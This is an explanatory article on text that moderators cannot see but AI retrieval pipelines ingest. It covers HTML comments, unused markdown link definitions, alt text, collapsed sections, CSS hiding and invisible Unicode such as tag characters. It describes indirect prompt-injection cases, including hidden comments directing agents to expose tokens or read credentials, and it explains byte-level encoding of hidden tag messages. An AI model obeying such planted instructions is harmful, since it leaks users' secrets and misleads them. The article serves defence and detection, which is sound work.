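# Text hidden from human moderators but visible to retrieval pipelines on user-editable platforms

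## How one submission becomes several different texts

A user-editable platform is a website, such as Wikipedia, GitHub, Reddit or Stack Overflow, where members of the public write the pages or posts. Moderators, many of them volunteers, check what people submit, usually by looking at the page as any visitor would. Search engines and AI systems collect the same contributions but mostly work from the code behind the page, or from text extracted from it. The two versions usually match, but where they differ, a contributor can put words into a search index or an AI system's input that no moderator has seen.

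### From submission to answer

The first version of a post is the stored source, which the platform's database keeps exactly as the author typed it. It may be in HTML (the markup language of web pages), markdown (a lighter notation in which asterisks make italics) or wikitext (Wikipedia's notation). Few people look at the stored source apart from the author and anyone who presses "edit", but programs that download a site's raw data get it in bulk.

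When someone requests the page, the platform converts the stored source into served HTML, often deleting markup it does not allow. It sends the served HTML to browsers and to crawlers, the programs that collect pages for search engines and AI companies. A browser then applies the style rules, runs the scripts and draws the rendered page, but many crawlers skip this step.

Moderators see a submission in the reviewer's view, which may be the rendered page, a queue of new posts, or a comparison of two revisions. The choice matters because a comparison on a wiki normally shows source text, while the rendered page shows only what the browser drew.

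In a retrieval pipeline, an extractor turns the source or the served HTML into plain text or markdown. A system could instead render each page as an image for a vision model to read, which would bring the machine's version much closer to what people see. The main obstacle is cost. In *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, a study of Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, Li (2026) reports that extracting text costs roughly a hundredth as much as rendering a document and reading the image.

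*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) gives a simple example of a retrieval pipeline, a test system built around 6,200 pages in the style of social media. The software cuts the extracted text into overlapping chunks of fixed size and stores them in an index. When a user asks a question, a retriever scores the chunks against it, either by the words they share or by a numerical measure of similar meaning. The best chunks, five by default, go into the prompt with the developer's instructions and the user's question, and the language model writes its answer from that prompt.

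A chunk reaches the prompt as plain text, without the page's font sizes, background colours or collapsed sections, so a sentence hidden in the post can look just like the opening line. The person asking the question would have trouble noticing this. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, point out that services which accept PDF uploads do not ordinarily show users the extracted text beside the document.

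### A post about a café

Suppose a forum accepts HTML and passes it on unaltered, and a member posts about a café on Mill Lane. The post has one visible sentence. An HTML comment below it, a note in the code that browsers do not display, explains how the member checked the hours. The post also includes a photograph of the café's chalkboard with alt text, a short description that screen readers read aloud to blind users. A collapsed section, which opens on a click, gives the holiday hours.

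Beautiful Soup, a popular Python library, is one example of an extractor. Its documentation presents the get_text command as the ordinary way to pull all the text from a page. According to a discussion on Launchpad, which hosts the library's bug tracker, the command by default joins ordinary strings and leaves out comments and stylesheets. It also leaves out alt text, which is a property of the image tag rather than a string between tags.

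| Part of the post | Moderator, on the rendered page | Source reader | Simple text extractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence: "The café on Mill Lane is open 8 to 4." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Comment: "Hours checked by phone in March." | No | Yes | No |
| Words in the photograph: "Closed Mondays" | Yes | No, only the image's address | No |
| Alt text: "Chalkboard beside the café door" | No | Yes | No |
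| Collapsed section, "Holiday hours": "Closed 24 December to 2 January." | Label only, until clicked | Yes | Label and text |

Nobody has done anything wrong here, but an AI system that relies on this extractor could tell a user about the Christmas closure, which appears in text that a hurried moderator never opened. The system would not receive the information that the café shuts on Mondays.

### The visibility gap

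Write v(d) for the text of a document d that a reviewer's view v displays, and e(d) for the text that an extractor e outputs. The visibility gap is whatever e(d) contains and v(d) lacks:

gap(d, v, e) = e(d) ∖ v(d)

When the moderator sees the rendered café post and the extractor is get_text, the gap is one line, the holiday closure. With an extractor that keeps comments and alt text, the gap grows to three passages, although the post has not changed. If the moderator sees the source instead, there is no gap with either extractor. Whether the post contains hidden text therefore depends on what the moderator sees and which program extracts the text.

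The same happens with other file types. Li compared ten widely used extractors by planting unique marker strings wherever an Office file can hold text and checking which markers each extractor output. For each of 19 kinds of location that a person cannot see in the default view, at least one extractor output the text. On PowerPoint files, markitdown exposed text from nine of these kinds of location and Docling from four. Li also defines the human view relative to a particular application, because Microsoft Office and LibreOffice may display the same file differently.

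Liu and Ming found the same dependence on the extractor in seven commercial AI services. They built 25 constructions that make a PDF's extracted text differ from its rendered page, and each service let through between 12 and 21 of them. The results depended more on the software that prepared the document than on which model the service used. One web chat product seemed to switch from page images to extracted text once a PDF grew long enough, which let through constructions that had not worked in short files. The text a model receives from a forum post also depends on the extractor, but these counts do not apply there because posts are neither PDFs nor slides.

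People can also see text that machines miss, as with the chalkboard. Li found 12 channels of this kind in Office files. One of the test documents is a manual whose page footer gives a maximum safe pressure of 80 psi. An extractor that processes only the body of the file drops the footer, and the resulting summary omits the limit even though every sentence in it may be correct.

Liu and Ming call extraction *sound* if it adds no material claim that the visible page lacks or contradicts, and *complete* if it loses no claim whose absence would change the outcome of the task. The word "material" excludes harmless differences. For example, the note about a phone call in March could fall into a visibility gap without making any answer worse.

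Subtracting one text from another misses changes in word order. Li built a slide that a person reads as "Contractor indemnifies Client" but several extractors output as "Client indemnifies Contractor". Both versions contain the same visible words, so subtraction finds no difference even though the meaning is reversed.

### Most hidden text is there for a reason

Web authors were hiding text long before language models existed, mostly for practical reasons. Wiki editors leave each other notes in comments, such as requests not to "correct" an unusual spelling. HTTP Archive's *Markup* (2024), part of a yearly survey of how people build web pages, found at least one HTML comment on 86% of mobile pages and alt attributes on about 92%. On 26% there were still comments meant for old versions of Internet Explorer, which Microsoft has retired. PDF's separate text layer, which Liu and Ming exploit,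 is used for search, copying and accessibility.

Hidden text can also cause disagreements without any intent to deceive. *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* (2026) compared answers from people and a language model to the same questions about shopping sites' privacy policies. The human and machine answers differed for one page because the policy text was in an inner layer of the HTML and the outer page contained none of it.

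A detector that raised an alarm at every concealed passage would therefore be useless. Li makes this point about presentations, noting that 71% of those in a sample of real files carry speaker notes. An attack also does not require concealment. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied how instructions aimed at AI systems appear on live web pages and found that the most common method, at 37.8%, was plain visible text.

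### Instructions, false claims and ranking words

What hidden text can do depends on what it contains, and three kinds of content cause trouble in different ways.

The best-known danger is a hidden instruction. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved chunks as one stream of text. Prompt injection means placing words in that stream that make the model depart from its task. It is direct when the user types the words and *indirect*, as Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) define it in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, when they arrive inside third-party content that the system collected in the normal course of its work. In the café post, an indirect injection would be a comment telling AI assistants to recommend some other café whatever the user asked. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced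 the concept and showed that text on a web page, invisible to visitors, could steer the Bing Chat assistant in the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser.

Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares the weakness to old telephone networks, which carried voices and switching commands on the same line. A caller who whistled the right tone could control the switch, and AT&T fixed this by moving the commands to a separate channel. Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which text typed into a form runs as a command. Programmers can prevent it by passing the text separately from the command. Language models have no equivalent fix so far. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between instructions and data in a prompt. Infosecurity Magazine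 reported in *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* that one of the NCSC's technical directors has warned that the problem may never go away entirely.

Hidden text can mislead a model without containing an instruction. If the collapsed section falsely claimed that the café had closed for good, a model could repeat this while doing what its developer asked. Li tested this with a compliance report containing a hidden false claim that a company held a security certificate. Four chat assistants and four coding agents together adopted the claim without comment in 65% of trials. Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot did so in all ten of their trials, and ChatGPT in none. Filters that search for commands will not catch such a claim, and training a model to ignore embedded instructions does not address it. Visible falsehoods also mislead models, but other readers of a wiki or forum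 can object to them, and hiding the claim removes that check.

Words planted to change ranking take effect before the model receives any text. *Web Spam Taxonomy* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) illustrates how early search engines scored pages. If "apple" makes up 6 of a page's 30 words, its frequency is 0.2. If 4 documents out of 40 contain the word, its rarity score is 40/4, or 10. Multiplying the two gives the page a score of 2 for "apple". Adding the word six more times in invisible type would raise the frequency to 12/36 and the score to about 3.3. Repetition raises the score less in newer formulas, but they still count whatever text the extractor supplies.

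Guo and Wei call the modern version retrieval poisoning and measure it separately from whether a model obeys planted instructions. They report the attack success rate for instructions, which is the share of test queries on which the model follows the planted text. For poisoning, they score the attacker's page as one divided by its position in the results, so moving from fourth place to first raises the score from 0.25 to 1. An attacker may well want both effects, since an instruction in a chunk that no query retrieves never reaches a model.

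Search engines have dealt with hidden keywords since their early days. The Stanford NLP Group's *Spam*, a section of a textbook on information retrieval, describes a page that repeats "maui golf real estate" in its background colour, so that search engines index the words but visitors don't see them. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005) reported that search engines gave little or no weight to keyword tags in page headers because spammers had abused them so heavily. They also warned that moderators of blogs and message boards might miss spam comments that used hiding techniques. Google (2007) told site owners to avoid hidden text. Its current policy still forbids hidden text whose sole purpose is to manipulate search engines, but permits tabs, tooltips and text for screen readers. The policy now also counts attempts to manipulate AI-generated answers in Google Search as spam. These measures don't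 protect a company that indexes forum posts for its own chatbot, so the company has to do its own filtering.

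## Comments, link definitions, alt text and collapsed sections

How that filtering should work depends on what happens to hidden text after a contributor submits it. The software that converts the post into a web page deletes some of this text and sends the rest to the browser, which may never display it or may display it only when the reader clicks or hovers.

| What happens to the text | Example | In the stored source | In the served HTML | On the screen |
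|---|---|---|---|---|
| The platform deletes it | Markdown link definition that no link uses | Yes | No | No |
| The platform sends it, but the browser does not draw it | Alt text of an image that has loaded | Yes | Yes | No |
| The browser draws it on request | Collapsed section | Yes | Yes | After a click |

A company that indexes served HTML never receives the text in the first row, but it does receive the text in the second, which someone has to remove or label. Collapsed text is harder to handle because it is usually ordinary content that readers want, so deleting it would make the index worse.

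### HTML comments

GitHub's help page *Basic writing and formatting syntax* presents comments as the way to keep content out of the rendered page.

Comments are often used in templates. A software project can put guidance in comments in its bug report form, and GitHub copies the form into every new report. People see the guidance while they type, but it isn't displayed after they post. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 143 million GitHub issues (bug reports and requests), pull requests (proposed code changes) and replies for hidden text aimed at AI systems. Language models picked out 13,141 candidates. In 60% of them, the hidden text came entirely from a project's template, so the person who posted it had not written it.

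GitHub's dialect of markdown extends CommonMark, a widely used standard. Its specification treats a comment as raw HTML, which the converter copies into its output unchanged. A comment at the start of a line continues, even across blank lines, until a line that contains the closing marker. If the author forgets that marker, the comment extends to the end of the post. GitHub, like many platforms, then cleans the HTML, and this step determines whether a comment reaches the browser. Comments therefore belong in the first row of the table on some platforms and in the second on others.

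Comments, link definitions, alt text and collapsed sections stay in the stored source, and most AI agents that work on GitHub receive this raw text, according to Nakibly and Babo. In one of their examples, from July 2026, a hidden comment in an apparently ordinary bug report told a Google project's AI agent to expose an access token.

A reviewer can find a comment by looking at the source. GitHub's "Code" button turns off rendering for markdown files, and comparing source revisions shows comments like any other line. If a comment is still in the served HTML, the browser's "view source" command will show it too. But few moderators would think to check the source of a post that looks normal.

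Comments are the easiest of these channels to close, since readers lose nothing when an indexer drops them. When Nakibly and Babo replayed real attacks against five models, removing the comments stopped every attack. But some software depends on comments. *String* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents use apps written as markdown files, with comments marking the parts that an agent can refer to. The most common AI-directed hidden text that Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub was notes that projects passed between their own agents, for example to claim a task. Anyone who can post in the same thread can forge such a note, so a project that keeps comments for this purpose needs to check who wrote them.

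The filter also has to parse the markdown. GitHub displays comments that appear inside code blocks, so a filter that only searched for comment markers would delete visible examples from a lesson on HTML. Other dialects have their own comment syntax. Retype, a tool for building documentation sites, removes everything between pairs of percent signs, which authors can use for to-do notes and unfinished drafts. A pipeline that read a Retype site's source and removed only HTML comments would index those notes and drafts.

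### One comment and two models

*When Skills Lie* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a comment in a Skill could change what an AI agent tries to do. A Skill is a markdown file that describes the tools available to an agent and how to use them. Programming assistants often load Skills from a project's folder. A user may check the rendered version of the file, which hides the comment, while the model receives the source.

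The researchers asked each model to format some code, which requires no sensitive information. One condition used a clean Skill, and another used the same visible text with an appended comment containing instructions to list the computer's environment variables (settings that often include passwords), read credential files and send data to an outside server. They counted an attack as successful if the model's output proposed any of three tools, for listing variables, reading files or making web requests, whether or not the tool ran.

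With the clean Skill, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.5-Air asked for the code or the file's location. With the comment added, both proposed using sensitive tools. The third condition kept the comment but added a defensive prompt that told the model to treat Skills as untrusted, leave sensitive data alone unless the user had authorised access, and report suspicious hidden instructions. Neither model then proposed using the tools, and both said they would ignore the hidden instructions.

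The experiment shows that the attack can work, but not how often. It reports six results, a "yes" or "no" for each model in each condition, without the number of runs. If each result comes from a single run, a "no" under the defence is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any attack success rate up to 95%. Concluding with the same confidence that the rate is below 5% would require 59 runs without a successful attack, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

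It is also unclear how much of the protection came from the prompt, because the defended condition had a second layer that blocked access to sensitive files and the listing of environment variables. The models' stated refusals suggest that the prompt provided most of the protection, but the researchers did not test it alone.

One code-formatting task cannot establish what would happen in a retrieval pipeline. An agent is supposed to follow instructions in a Skill but use a retrieved forum post only as material for an answer, so a model may well be more likely to obey the Skill. The experiment had no human reviewers, so it does not estimate how many people would miss the comment. It also did not test the same instructions in visible text, so it cannot show whether putting them in a comment changed how the models responded.

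### Markdown that produces no output

Markdown lets authors keep web addresses out of their sentences by defining them elsewhere in the file. The café post from the previous section could look like this:

```
The café on Mill Lane is open 8 to 4 ([opening hours][hours]).

[hours]: /mill-lane/hours
[phone]: /mill-lane/phone "Hours checked by phone in March"
```

The first definition supplies the address for the words "opening hours". No link uses the label "phone", so the second definition has no effect, and a visitor sees one sentence with one link. According to GitHub's specification, an unused definition "contributes nothing to the document". A file containing only definitions has no visible content. In *Do these "links" render as expected?*, a thread on the CommonMark forum, one participant confirms that an unmatched definition does not appear in the output and agrees that the standard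 should be more explicit about this.

Most leftovers of this kind are probably innocent. An author may have deleted a link and forgotten its definition, or may paste the same list of addresses at the end of every file. But a definition can also hold other text. Its label can be up to 999 characters long, and its title, the part in quotation marks, can run over several lines as long as none of them is blank. If two definitions share a label, the converter uses the first and ignores the other. GitHub recommends warning the author when this happens. CommonMark changed only some wording in the rules for these links between versions 0.30 and 0.31.2, so newer converters should treat them the same way.

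An unused link definition can affect a page's layout even though it isn't displayed. The forum thread *Is the link reference definition behavior under-specified?* gives the example of an empty list item followed by a line containing the letter x. The x appears below the list, but if the item contains a definition, the x appears inside the item. A reviewer who noticed the odd layout still couldn't tell what the definition said.

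Tables and code blocks can lose text too. If a row has more cells than the table's header, GitHub's converter ignores the extra ones. The opening line of a code block can name the programming language, and in the specification's example the converter keeps the language and drops the words after it. The specification does not require this, so another converter could keep those words.

All this text exists only in the stored source. A search engine that crawls the finished pages won't receive it, but a coding assistant that reads a project's files will, as will a company that downloads a forum's posts as markdown. Removing comments won't remove this text, because none of these constructs is a comment. The company could instead convert the markdown with the same software the platform uses and extract text from the result, which would drop whatever the platform drops. Moderators have to read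 the source to find the text. It is visible there, although a list of addresses at the bottom of a long file is easy to skip.

### Alt text, titles and accessibility labels

Converting the markdown first does not remove text that is meant to be in the served HTML. Alt text, the most common example, serves software as well as blind readers. HTML5 Accessibility (2024) lists translation services and many search engines as programs that process text but cannot automatically process images. A retrieval pipeline that keeps alt text is therefore using it as intended. In the café post, better alt text for the chalkboard would have supplied the missing fact that the café closes on Mondays.

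A markdown author types an image's description in square brackets before the image's address, and the converter turns the description into the alt attribute. GitHub recommends keeping only the plain words, which means removing the address of any link in the description but keeping the link's text.

Browsers normally show alt text only when the image is missing or switched off. According to guidance from the W3C, the web's main standards body, they usually put it in the space reserved for the image, and if it doesn't fit, some cut it short and others show nothing. A moderator who turns images off will therefore see short alt text but may miss long alt text, which has the most room for unwanted content. A moderation tool that listed each image beside its full alt text would be more reliable.

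Alt text that is unrelated to its image is more suspicious than alt text that is long, because a chart or map can need several sentences of description. A moderator or a vision model could check whether the text matches the image.

The title attribute can go on any HTML element and is for what dee.underscore.world's *HTML and captions* calls "advisory information". Desktop browsers usually show it in a small box when the pointer rests on the element. Phones have no pointer, so most readers using one will never see it. In markdown, the quoted words after a link's address become its title. If an editor added a link labelled "phone" to the café post, the note about March would become a tooltip instead of being deleted.

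Accessibility labels name the parts of a page for people who use screen readers. A button that shows only a magnifying glass might have the word "Search" in an attribute called aria-label. Browsers combine these labels with the visible text into an outline of the page called the accessibility tree.

AI agents that operate websites often use this tree because the HTML is so long. In an example from *Building Browser Agents* (2025), one text box labelled "Total Weight (kg)" took more than 100 lines of HTML. The tree gives each element's role, label, description and focus state. Agents on Android phones use a similar tree, which *Not an A11y* (2026) describes as cheaper and more reliable than screenshots alone. The paper treats the tree as untrusted because it can contain hidden elements as well as text from web pages, notifications and calendar entries.

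Researchers already use these labels in attack tests. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) has five test instructions for the structure of a page, four of them in aria-labels. Members of the public often can't do the same, because Markdown has no syntax for aria-label. They would need a platform that accepts raw HTML and keeps the attribute.

A platform can't delete alt text and labels without harming blind users, who rely on them. But a company building an index can leave this text out and lose the information it gives about images, or keep it and mark each piece as an image description or a label, so that later stages of the pipeline can treat it with more caution than the body of the post.

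### Collapsed sections and spoiler tags

Collapsed sections keep long posts readable. GitHub's *Organizing information with collapsed sections* suggests them for technical details that may not interest every reader of an issue. The author puts the text inside an HTML `details` element with a visible label, the `summary`. According to *Interactive elements*, a chapter of WHATWG's HTML standard, the browser shows only the summary unless the `details` element has the `open` attribute.

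The served HTML contains the complete text from the start, which is how the extractor got the café's holiday hours. Some websites instead fetch a collapsible panel's text from the server after a click. A crawler that doesn't click will miss that text, so the visibility gap doesn't arise.

A reviewer can't rely on a collapsed section's label, because the author chooses it and no browser checks that it matches the contents. WHATWG gives an innocent example, a collapsed form headed "Name & Extension". The heading shows what users can change but not the current values, which WHATWG calls "less than ideal". Authors can also group sections so that opening one closes the others. WHATWG warns that this can frustrate people who want to look at several at once. A moderator checking a long post would have this problem. The grouping works on a user-editable platform only if the platform keeps the attribute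 that creates it.

A moderator can sometimes find text in a collapsed section by searching the page, but has to guess a word that the text contains. Closed sections used to hide their contents from everyone, but the find command in Chromium browsers, such as Chrome, can now reveal them (scottohara.me, 2022). This follows a change to the HTML standard that makes a section open when the search finds a match inside it (Arhar, 2021, *Implement auto-expanding details*). According to a bug report on GitHub, the site's own stylesheet blocked this feature in issues and pull requests, though the company may have fixed it since.

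Forums use spoiler tags to cover plot twists and puzzle answers until the reader clicks. Implementations vary, but the page typically includes the text and hides it with styling, so an extractor treats it like any other text. A chatbot that draws on a film forum could therefore reveal an ending that a poster had hidden.

Since readers want this text, platforms would do better to change the reviewer's view. They could show moderators every post with its sections open and its spoilers uncovered, which would mean some extra scrolling for moderators but leave the public page as it is. An indexer could also record that a passage came from a collapsed section and store the section's heading with it. Otherwise, cutting the text into fixed-size chunks may separate the passage from its heading, and the model could receive "Closed 24 December to 2 January" without "Holiday hours".

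### Hiding text with styles

The best-known ways to hide words on a web page are white text on a white background, zero-size letters and text placed off the screen. All three use CSS, the language that sets a page's colours, sizes and layout, and they are mainly available to people who run their own websites.

*Clouding the Mirror* (Koide, Nakano and Chiba, 2026) studies an extreme case, phishing sites whose operators want to fool both visitors and the AI systems that check for fraud. The operators control the web address, HTML and styling, and need only keep the fake login page working and avoid making visitors suspicious. They can hide text in comments, page metadata and elements marked as hidden. They can also make text fully transparent, place it outside the visible area or give it nearly the same colour as the background. Visitors can reveal text that blends into the background by selecting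 it, because highlighting changes the colours.

A forum member controls little more than the body of a post. The platform supplies the stylesheet, and most platforms strip styling from contributors' text, although some wikis allow some. GitHub strips it, according to Nakibly and Babo. The words remain, so a sentence that its author tried to hide with styling is visible to readers. Experiments on pages that an attacker fully controls therefore overstate what a contributor could do with CSS on most forums.

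The protection applies only on the platform that strips the styles. A GitHub project's README, its introductory file, often also appears on package registries (sites that distribute software), on documentation sites and in code editor previews. Nakibly and Babo note that these apply the styling. A moderator on GitHub would see the hidden sentence, but a developer looking at the same file on a registry would not. An AI assistant that read the file's source would receive the sentence either way.

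A platform that removes text colours can still allow them through another feature. GitHub lets users write formulas in LaTeX, a notation for mathematics that supports coloured text. Nakibly and Babo searched READMEs for hiding techniques, including formulas coloured to match the page background. White formulas would be obvious to a reviewer using GitHub's dark colour scheme.

Filters for comments or attributes will not catch text hidden by styling, because the text can be in an ordinary HTML paragraph and the CSS rule that hides it may be in a separate stylesheet. To find the hidden text, a filter has to apply the styles as a browser would and then check the text's colour, size and position.

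## Invisible Unicode characters

Moderators can catch text hidden in comments, link definitions and attributes by reading the stored source. Invisible Unicode characters are harder to catch because edit boxes usually don't display them either. They are part of the text itself, so a program that strips comments, attributes and styles leaves them in place.

### Characters that draw nothing

Unicode is the standard that assigns a number, called a code point, to every character in the world's writing systems. Programmers write code points in base 16 after "U+", so capital A is U+0041. A glyph is the shape a font supplies for a character. Some characters have no glyph because they control how software treats the characters around them, for example whether a line may break at that point. They also have no width, so unlike an ordinary space, they leave no visible gap.

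If a device has no font for a letter, the Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard, recommends showing a box so that readers know something is there. But it recommends that programs show nothing for most formatting characters they don't support, since these would have been invisible anyway. The standard marks these characters with a property called Default_Ignorable_Code_Point. It also allows programs to offer a "Show Hidden" mode that reveals them, which would be useful in a moderation tool.

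Whether a character is invisible depends partly on the program displaying it. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested the 235 characters in Unicode's "Control" and "Format" categories in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file. It reports that 130 had no visible effect, but that some of these may still show up in certain browsers or editors.

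### Four families

| Family | Code points | Proper use |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-width characters | Mainly U+200B to U+200D, U+2060 and U+FEFF | Marking word breaks, joining or separating letters, combining emoji |
| Tags block | U+E0000 to U+E007F | Flags of England, Scotland and Wales |
| Variation selectors | U+FE00 to U+FE0F and U+E0100 to U+E01EF | Choosing between forms of one character |
| Bidirectional controls | Twelve characters, including U+202A to U+202E and U+2066 to U+2069 | Ordering text that mixes, say, Hebrew and English |

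The zero width space (U+200B) shows where a line may break in Thai, Khmer and other languages that don't put spaces between words. The zero width non-joiner (U+200C) separates letters that would otherwise connect. Persian spelling relies on it in words such as *mi-khāham* ("I want"), where the last letter of the prefix *mi-* should not connect to the next letter. Iran's national character standard calls the non-joiner a "pseudo space", according to *Special Areas and Format Characters*, a chapter of the Unicode standard. The zero width joiner (U+200D) signals that characters should connect more closely, and it also combines emoji. A woman emoji and a laptop emoji with a joiner between them appear as one picture of a woman at a computer.

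A variation selector follows a character and picks one of its forms, such as the coloured version of a heart or a particular shape of a Chinese character. There are 256 selectors, 16 in the original range and 240 in a later one (*Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models*, 2025). A selector works only if the Unicode Consortium has listed its pairing with the character before it, so after an ordinary English letter it changes nothing on the screen.

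Bidirectional controls are also invisible, but they mostly cause trouble by changing the display order of visible text. Someone can store a word backwards and add a control that makes it display forwards. The reader and the extractor then get the same letters in different orders, much as in Li's slide about the contractor and the client. The known risk on code hosts is Trojan Source, an attack that uses these controls to show reviewers a different program from the one the computer runs.

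### The Tags block, from language labels to hidden messages

The consortium added the Tags block in 2001 so that plain text could include invisible labels identifying its language. Of the block's 97 characters, 95 copy the letters, digits, punctuation and space of ASCII, the basic English character set. Because the copies had their own code points, software could distinguish a label from the text and skip it.

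Hardly anyone needed this, because HTML and other markup languages could already label languages. The Unicode Consortium concluded that the scheme was complicated and unnecessary, and deprecated the characters in version 5.1 of the standard, in 2008. It restored most of them for use in emoji in version 8.0, and one more in version 9.0. The emoji for the flag of Wales is encoded as a black flag, the tag letters g, b, w, l and s, and a closing tag. The flags of England and Scotland follow the same pattern. Using tags to label languages is still "strongly discouraged", according to the consortium's code chart.

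On 11 January 2024, the researcher Riley Goodside showed that a language model could read these characters as text, according to Cisco's *Understanding and Mitigating Unicode Tag Prompt Injection*. Goodside gave ChatGPT ordinary-looking text that contained instructions hidden in tag letters, and ChatGPT followed them by asking an image generator for a picture. A few days later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger suggested in *ASCII Smuggler Tool*, a post on the blog Embrace The Red, that models had learned to read tags because their training data contained some.

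Rehberger also pointed out that people can copy hidden text and pass it on without knowing. An editor who pastes such a passage into a wiki may therefore be innocent. Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* gives a harmless example, hiding a phrase between square brackets and listing the characters that are really there.

*AI chatbots vulnerable to data theft via hidden Unicode characters*, a Candid.Technology article that draws on reporting by Ars Technica, describes uneven responses from AI companies in autumn 2024. ChatGPT's website no longer processed the characters, although OpenAI's developer interface had done so until shortly before. In late September, Microsoft began stripping them from Copilot users' input. Google's Gemini behaved inconsistently.

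### Finding one hidden letter

The tag version of a character is its ordinary code point plus E0000, so the tag version of A (U+0041) is U+E0041. Most web pages store text in an encoding called UTF-8, which needs four bytes for a code point this large. It splits the number's 21 binary digits into groups of three, six, six and six, and puts a fixed prefix before each group:

```
U+E0041    011       100000    000001    000001
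UTF-8      11110011  10100000  10000001  10000001
Base 16    F3        A0        81        81
```

A browser that receives these four bytes in the middle of a sentence normally draws nothing. A search for the letter A also misses them, because they don't include its byte, 41. A defender can instead search for the bytes F3 A0 80 and F3 A0 81. Every character in the Tags block, and no other character, starts with one of these sequences. Characters in the later range of variation selectors start with F3 A0 followed by a byte from 84 to 87. This search should run on the extractor's output, since HTML can also represent a character as a numeric code, which the extractor converts.

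The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into numbered pieces for a language model, doesn't skip characters just because they are invisible. *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* lists the token numbers that several models' tokenizers assign to variation selectors. Many tokenizers can fall back on individual bytes, so they can represent any character. The tag letters are in alphabetical order, which gives a model a regular pattern to learn. A model that can run code doesn't need to have learned the pattern, because it can recover the message by subtracting E0000 from each code point.

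Counting characters is another way to find hidden text. The café post's visible sentence, "The café on Mill Lane is open 8 to 4.", has 37 characters and takes up 38 bytes, because é takes two. If the post's author added the note "Hours checked by phone in March." in tag characters, the sentence would look the same but have 69 characters and take up 166 bytes. A moderation tool could flag posts that contain many more characters than they display.

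### Whether models still decode the characters

In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic with 30 trivia questions, each containing an invisible instruction to give a different answer. Some instructions used tag characters, and others used a binary code built from two zero-width characters. The binary code needs eight invisible characters for every letter, so even a short message produces a long run that a filter can detect. Graves counted a response as following the hidden instruction only if it gave the hidden answer and left out the answer to the visible question.

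Without tools or a hint that hidden text existed, none of the models followed the instruction in more than 1.1% of trials. With a tool for running Python code but still no hint, the rates ranged from 0% to 11%. The rates became high only when the prompt also revealed that certain code points held a message or explained how to decode it. With the tool and such a hint, Claude Opus 4 obeyed every instruction in tag characters.

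The more effective encoding differed by company. With the tool and a hint, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the instructions in zero-width characters and almost none of those in tag characters. Claude Opus 4 followed more of the instructions in tag characters, though it still followed 48% to 68% of the zero-width ones. Graves suggests that differences between the companies' tokenizers or training data may explain this. A filter that removes only tag characters would leave some models exposed to zero-width instructions.

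For a forum or wiki, the results without hints matter most, because someone who writes a post doesn't control the developer's prompt. These results suggest that invisible instructions alone seldom work on a model that only answers questions, and that agents with code tools are more at risk. But most conditions had only 90 trials. One success in 90 is 1.1%, and at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as about 6%. Graves also put the hidden text inside the user's own question, where a model may be more likely to follow it than in a retrieved chunk.

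In the paper's tests, Claude Sonnet 4 followed politely worded instructions 43.7% of the time and aggressively worded ones, which began with an order to ignore all previous instructions, 59.6% of the time. The wording may not explain any of this difference, because the aggressive version appeared only in prompts that explained the decoding in full, while the polite figure also includes prompts with no hint. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.2 followed the aggressive instructions less often despite the extra help, which is better evidence that they had learned to resist them.

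These tests cover models that companies had released by early 2026, and later ones may behave differently. They also don't cover hidden false claims.

### Splitting words that people can see

A message in tag characters does little to raise a page's ranking in keyword search. The tag version of "hours" has different code points from the ordinary word, so a search for "hours" won't match it unless the software has converted one into the other. The page therefore usually needs matching visible text to appear in the results.

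Invisible characters can also disrupt how software processes visible text. If someone puts a zero width space in the middle of "hours", readers still see "hours", but a program may find two fragments or one unknown word, so a search for "hours" may miss the page. A forum's banned-word filter can fail for the same reason, which gives spammers a reason unrelated to AI to insert these characters.

Boucher, Pajola and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Big Brother*, measured the effect on search engines. They copied articles from Simple English Wikipedia and made several altered versions of each. Some versions had a zero-width character between every pair of letters. Another stored the text backwards after a right-to-left override, a control character that made it display normally. The researchers loaded all 224,219 articles into Elasticsearch, a search engine that companies run themselves. To test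 Google and Bing, they put 100 randomly chosen articles on a public website, but after a year of trying they had not got Google to index every page.

They first searched for each article by its ordinary title, looking only at pages with one kind of alteration. The table gives the share of pages missing from the first page of results, compared with unaltered pages.

| Alteration | Google | Bing | Elasticsearch |
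|---|---|---|---|
| Zero width space | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| Zero width non-joiner | 1% | 98% | 99% |
| Zero width joiner | 2% | 98% | 99% |
| Right-to-left override | 100% | 77% | 99% |

Google evidently handled the two joiners but not the zero width space, while the other engines handled none of the characters reliably. The Unicode standard advises search software to ignore most formatting characters, so these failures were avoidable.

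The researchers also searched with altered titles, because an attacker might want a page to appear only for certain people. In their example, someone promotes an unproven drug on social media and writes its name with invisible characters. A reader who copies the name into a search engine finds only the promoter's pages, since no others spell it that way, and may conclude that everyone agrees about the drug. A reader who types the name gets ordinary results. In Elasticsearch, searches for altered titles returned the matching pages about as reliably as searches for ordinary titles returned ordinary pages. The exception was the zero width space, which made pages almost impossible to find with either the altered or the ordinary title.

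In a milder test than inserting a character between every pair of letters, Boucher and colleagues put one to nine characters at random places in 100 ordinary questions and searched the whole web. Nine zero-width spaces changed the results by 68% on Google and 87% on Bing. A single character often had less effect, since it might not fall in an important word, but three direction controls replaced most of Google's results.

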